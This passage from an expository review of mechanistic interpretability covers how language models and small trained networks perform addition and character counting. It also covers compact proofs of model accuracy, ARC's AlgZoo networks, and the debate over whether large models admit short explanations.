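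Switching off a neuron doesn't clearly distinguish the accounts, because both predict the most damage to sums where that neuron fires strongly, as Nikankin and colleagues found. The direction of the errors would be more informative. If the neurons work as a coordinated group, removing one neuron's arrow should push the total in a direction that can be calculated from the others. Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, one for odd sums and one for even sums, and the model's probability shifted to neighbouring answers. But with only two positions on the circle, a rotation is the same as the rule "even plus odd is odd", so a real test would need neurons with longer periods.

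The fairest comparison would replace the same neurons twice, once with fitted waves and once with on-off rules, using the same number of coefficients each time. Kantamneni and Tegmark's 75% provides the fitted-wave half of this comparison for GPT-J. The knockout experiments of Nikankin and colleagues don't provide the other half, because removing a neuron shows that the model depends on it but not that the proposed rule describes it well. For Llama, one could also fit the products of waves in each group of neurons and check whether cos · cos and sin · sin have equal and opposite coefficients, the pattern that revealed the addition formula in the modular network.

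### Longer numbers and written-out sums

Most of these experiments use numbers that the model reads as one token. Llama 3 has a token for every number up to 999, but Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, reads each digit separately and must combine them. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes work in which Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. Separate circuits resemble schoolbook addition more than a single helix does, although the model could still represent each digit on a circle with period 10.

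Carrying also becomes more important with longer numbers. In *Close enough?*, Wen and colleagues attribute errors in sums of about ten digits to noise in an internal carry signal. When the noise pushes this signal across the boundary between two digits, a digit comes out one too high or too low. GPT-J's errors on two-digit sums had a different cause, so an explanation that works for short sums may not apply to long ones.

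A model can also write out a long sum column by column, which leaves only one-digit sums and carries to compute at each step. The overall algorithm is then visible in the text, and the question of whether the model uses waves or tables applies only to each small step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an intervention that changes the carry into one column of a four-digit sum while keeping the other digits fixed. The paper also compares the probabilities a model gives, at different stages of training, to 15 as the result of 6 + 8 + 1 and to 14, the result without the carry.

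The newest models whose circuits these studies traced in detail, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were released in 2024. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models share the mechanism they found. It is still unclear whether larger and more recent models add in the same way.

### Counting characters

Wave-like representations and detectors also occur together in a task with no sums in the prompt. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens of different lengths, not individual characters, so it has to track how many characters the line already contains.

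Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents this count as a position on a curve in a few dimensions of its activations. Each sparse feature is active over a limited range of counts, which corresponds to one stretch of the curve. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Studied one at a time, the features look like rules such as "about 40 characters so far", but together they trace a continuous curve.

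The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to find the position on the curve, and attention heads then "twist" the curve, which can help to compare two numbers. If two counts sit at angles on similar curves, turning one curve by a fixed amount lines up their positions when the counts differ by a particular number, such as the space left for the next word. This is related to the Clock's third step, which turns the sum back by the angle of each possible answer, but the twist doesn't require the curve to be an exact circle.

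T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* used the same line-breaking task to study models with public weights. It also found sparse features whose responses peak around one position in the line and fall off on either side. Automatically generated labels for these features often missed their role in counting.

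## How short, complete and typical the recovered explanations are

Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons account for most of what one layer contributes when Llama adds numbers. This explanation is short, but it leaves out the other layers. A longer one could cover more, and the usual scores don't show whether the added coverage justifies the added length. The fraction of variance explained, for example, measures how much a formula covers but not how long it is. It is also an average, so a formula that explains 95% of the variance could still be badly wrong on a few inputs.

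### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a test that considers both the length and coverage of an explanation. A better explanation should let researchers guarantee higher accuracy with a proof of the same length. Wu and colleagues later applied this test to permutation networks.

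One study tested 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no layer of neurons, and on average they get 99.92% of all inputs right. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the numbers it attends to into the logits. For the input 10, 20, 39, 40, about 77% of the head's attention goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39, so 40 gets the highest logit.

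A proof here consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this number can't be higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure the length of the proof by how many arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns zero gives a correct and very short proof, but a useless one. At the other extreme, a program can run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The proofs that use an explanation lie in between (the operation counts are approximate):

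| Proof | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Check only pairs of numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The third column counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the explanation is correct. Without an explanation, every logit for every input is a separate number, for a total of 64⁵, or about a billion.

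The proof in the second row relies on the fact that this kind of transformer must get some inputs right if it gets certain simpler ones right. For example, it must be right on 12, 30, 55, 7 if it is right on the simpler inputs that also end in 7 and have 55 as their largest number, but contain only one of 12 and 30. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) ways to choose three numbers, so the program has far fewer cases to check.

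Considering fewer than three numbers at a time requires knowledge of the particular weights, as the averaging trick illustrates. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is f + g, and both parts depend on the same input number y. When y is 1, f is 5 and g is 0. When y is 2, f is 0 and g is 5. The lead is always 5, but adding the smallest f to the smallest g guarantees only 0. If g hardly depends on anything except y, adding its average for each y to f before looking for the smallest value recovers the 5. To use the trick, a researcher has to know which quantities barely vary once y is fixed.

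The guarantee also depends on how closely the network follows the explanation. The short proofs treat the attention scores as depending only on how large a number is. Networks that came closer to this tended to get higher guarantees than others with proofs of the same length. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variance in the guarantee.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, regardless of how researchers found the explanation. But clumsy mathematics can also produce a low guarantee, so Wu and colleagues did not treat a guarantee of 0% as refuting the coset account.

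### Reading the ReLU layer as an integral

The ReLU layer is the part of the addition networks that earlier work explained least, and the transformers that find the largest number don't have one. Yip and colleagues studied this layer in a Pizza network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues had shown that such a layer doubles the midpoint's angle, but only by running it on every pair of inputs. By the standard of compact proofs, this is brute force, and it doesn't explain how the neurons double an angle.

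Each neuron mostly handles one frequency. Let w be the angle per step at that frequency. Apart from the Pizza's extra factor, which is the same for all these neurons, a neuron with starting angle φ receives cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). Its weight to answer c is close to cos(wc + 2φ), with double the starting angle, as in the construction with squaring neurons. If there were infinitely many neurons, spread evenly around the circle, adding up their contributions would amount to calculating an integral over φ:

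∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

To see why, let θ be the whole angle inside the ReLU. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero over a full circle. The cosine part integrates to ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), because the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ is exactly ⅔. The calculation doesn't require approximating ReLU with a parabola.

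A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up thin rectangles under the curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its height is the curve's value at the neuron's starting angle, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights.

This interpretation leads to a short proof. The slope of the curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle, the rectangle is too high or too low by at most 2d. Adding up these limits for all the neurons gives a limit on the total error that holds for every a, b and c. The program goes through the list of neurons once instead of running the layer on all 3,481 pairs. (This covers only the half of ReLU that comes from |x|. The other half is linear, so it is easy to calculate separately.)

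The true error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, but the proof guaranteed only an upper bound of 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% is evidence for the explanation, but an error of half the signal could still change which answer scores highest, so the proof limits the error in the layer's output without guaranteeing the network's accuracy. The bound is loose partly because the starting angles cover the circle unevenly, with gaps that vary about as much as those between randomly placed points. Rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues have no quick way to calculate by how much.

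The integral also leaves out part of the mechanism. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the network's logits, but the Clock formula explained 98%, even though this network can't multiply with attention. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, weaker wave in each neuron's input, usually at twice the main frequency. Like the weaker circles that Zhong and colleagues found, this wave helps when a and b are almost opposite and the Pizza's main signal nearly vanishes. Someone who described each neuron only by its largest wave would have discarded the second one as noise.

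### Small errors that add up

A proof is a stricter test than an ordinary ablation, because the researcher must assume that the unexplained part of the network takes the most harmful values possible. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single attention head, whose scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. Replacing the product with a simple pattern causes only a small error. But when they simplified each table separately and assumed the errors combine in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could follow a simple algorithm and still have no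 short proof that it works.

Deeper networks make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend compact proofs to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. Researchers had to write the earlier proofs by hand for each task. The paper replaces this step with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared set of features, and shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof in principle. If a layer can magnify differences in its input by at most a factor K, then

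error after the layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error from the layer

With K = 2, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 over ten layers, even if no layer added any new error. The paper obtains meaningful limits for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model.

Some of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted on average for only 30% of the total size of the features' inputs to it. Keeping only that feature at each neuron in the middle layer retained 10% of the performance that the full set of features had preserved. With a crosscoder trained to reduce such overlap, the same test retained 63%. The language model was the same in both cases, so some of the overlap must come from the choice of features rather than from the model.

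### Whether the solved cases are unusual

Modular addition has an exact symmetry and a short solution that mathematicians knew long before anyone trained a network on it. So a researcher who finds waves in the weights can guess what they are for. This is a considerable advantage, because the same kind of network, trained on multiplication, looked disorganised until Nguyen put the numbers in the right order.

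Work on InceptionV1 provides some evidence that people can also recognise structure they didn't expect. Olah and colleagues say that one might have guessed that a vision network would contain curve detectors, but they had not anticipated high-low frequency detectors, which confused them at first. These neurons seem to help find the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. The researchers also expected the weights between features to be messy but found regular patterns. However, each of these discoveries concerns a small piece of the network, whereas the explanation of the addition networks runs from input to output.

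Training to almost zero loss probably helps with such complete explanations. By the time Nanda and colleagues analysed their network, weight decay had removed most of the memorised answers, which left one main method to explain. Language models can't reach zero loss on new text because the next word isn't always predictable, so they may never reach a similar point where only one method remains. InceptionV1 also makes many mistakes, yet its curve detectors are readable, so a low loss may matter more for explaining a whole network than for recognising parts of it.

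The curve detectors are also only five layers from the pixels, so researchers can follow every chain of connections back to the image. Later features are harder to study. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that detects dogs' heads from any angle and suggest testing it with a three-dimensional model of a dog, but say that some of their tests take a lot of effort for such features. In the layer after mixed3b, some neurons that respond to curves already seem to detect objects, such as the tilted rims of cups. Even the ten curve detectors took a long time to explain. Olah and colleagues introduced them in 2020, and the full account of their circuit appeared in 2021.

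Researchers are also more likely to publish the networks and neurons they manage to decipher. Olah estimated that he and his colleagues understood about 3,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well, which leaves around 7,000 that they didn't. A more direct sign of selection comes from language models that OpenAI's interpretability team trained to be easy to read. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by a member of the team, acknowledges that neurons and connections chosen at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits the team picked out.

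Studies that report on every network they trained give a better idea of what is typical. Yip and colleagues checked their explanation on 151 networks that differed only in random seed. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Across those 100, the true error of the integral was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. In 78 of them, the angles were also closely doubled at every key frequency, so about half of the 151 networks fitted the description well. The guarantees of Wu and colleagues for networks trained on permutations also covered only about half of the networks. The others may use much the same method less neatly. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers were more uniform, and all 151 of them seemed to use the same mechanism.

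### A network with 432 weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. It is a good test of whether small size makes a network easy to understand. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read one number at a time and update a small set of ReLU neurons after each.

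| Length of list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | over 99.99% | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

Under ARC's strict definition of understanding, an explanation must lead to an estimate of the network's accuracy that follows from the weights and not from running examples. Each check in the explanation adds bits to a total, and it adds more the less likely its result was by chance. Finding that a weight is positive adds one bit, for instance, and finding that two quantities agree to one part in 2¹¹ adds about 11. Any remaining surprise at the true accuracy is also added. Understanding is complete if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. For the smallest network, the total was about 40 bits, which ARC considers a plausible match for that number.

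In the largest of the three networks, ARC found several neurons that track the maximum of all the numbers so far except one. These maxima are useful because the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it then equals the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that gets 99% of lists right. But most neurons in the trained network have no counterpart in the hand-built one, and 11 of the 16 are still unexplained.

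The task therefore has a short solution and the network is tiny, yet the explanation is incomplete. One reason may be a shortage of neurons. ARC's hand-built network has 22, but the trained network has only 16. The addition network of Nanda and colleagues has 512, far more than the five that Pearce and colleagues needed for a similar sum when the numbers were already on a circle. Yip and colleagues describe neurons that together approximate an integral, and the approximation also becomes more accurate as the number of neurons grows. When a network has neurons to spare, each may be able to do one simple job instead of serving several purposes, as it has to when there are too few. Training the same kind of network with 50 or 100 neurons on lists of ten would test this.

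The network's 95.3% accuracy also makes it harder to explain. If it were always right, a researcher would only have to show that its method works, but it is wrong on one list in 21, so the researcher also has to work out where its approximations fail.

### The dispute over large networks

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large networks are unlikely to have the short descriptions that researchers want. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could describe the model, they argue, engineers could probably replace it with something far smaller. They believe that much of a network's complexity handles cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. A short explanation omits these cases, which are often the ones where a system is dangerous.

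The argument about replacing the model is weaker than it looks. A few lines of trigonometry describe what the addition network does, even though it has about 227,000 weights. A network can be much larger than its finished algorithm requires, perhaps because the extra size makes the algorithm easier to learn. A paragraph is also an unusually strict limit on the length of an explanation. Programmers can work with a large program without remembering all its source code, because they can look up the part they need.

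The argument about exceptions is stronger. Even for the transformers that find the largest of four numbers, shortening the description lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 95% to 70%. The hand-set curve detectors lacked the originals' tolerance of colour and texture. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter language model that handled one task. Those parts worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

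*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as a goal, though it concedes that this may be impossible. Its main evidence is that explanations have become simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model chooses the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and they didn't try to explain the layers of neurons. OpenAI's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and says that a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. The post says that studying small models this way should reveal recurring motifs that make larger models easier to understand.

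The two explanations are of different models. The OpenAI team trained new models with most connections removed, whereas the earlier study examined an existing model without changing it. The new circuits show that a network can perform such behaviours with very few parts, but an ordinary network may use more. The post's author guesses that the method could be extended to existing models.

One reader replied that no person could fully understand a large model, because the world is full of detail and the model absorbs much of it. Looking up only the relevant part doesn't completely solve the problem, because to be certain of an answer about that part, a person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Gross and colleagues met the same difficulty when they had to assume the worst about everything unexplained.

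Some researchers who once hoped for complete explanations have changed their aims. Neel Nanda, who worked on the best-known analysis of modular addition, now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems, with test tasks to measure progress. Wiblin's July 2025 interview with him describes a more modest hope, that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other methods. The team's change of direction reflects a judgement about where research effort is best spent, and doesn't imply that large networks lack compact structure.

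ARC still aims for complete explanations but is willing to accept ones that people can't read. It wants an automatic method that estimates a network's accuracy, or any other quantity of interest, from its weights at least as well as random sampling does for the same amount of computation. Such a method could make full use of the network's structure without producing a description short enough for anyone to read. ARC says achieving this for the 432-parameter network would be a major breakthrough.

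### Learning rules, motifs and whole networks

A short account of how a network learns doesn't explain what it has learned. The training program, training data and random seed determine the weights, apart from small rounding differences between machines. For the addition network, these would fit on a page, because a one-line rule generates the data. But nobody could tell from that page that the network uses waves without running the training or doing a lot of mathematics. Compact proofs avoid this confusion because their length is counted in operations rather than words. A language model's training program is also fairly short, but its training text is enormous and full of facts that no rule generates.

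A motif, such as building a curve out of its tangents, can also have a short description even when the whole network does not. Suppose a language model used the same circuit to recall the capital of every country. A paragraph might describe the circuit, but a complete description would still need a list of nearly 200 capitals, because no general rule gets from Australia to Canberra. For modular addition, one rule replaces all 12,769 entries in the table. Large networks probably contain both kinds of knowledge, but nobody has measured the proportions.

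One could estimate how much a model reuses a limited number of motifs by describing it one behaviour at a time and recording how much each new behaviour adds to the description. The additions should get shorter if the model mostly reuses motifs, and stay about the same length if it consists mostly of facts and exceptions. The comparison would be meaningful only if the descriptions were accurate enough to replace the parts they describe. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of accuracy that interpretability researchers have devised.
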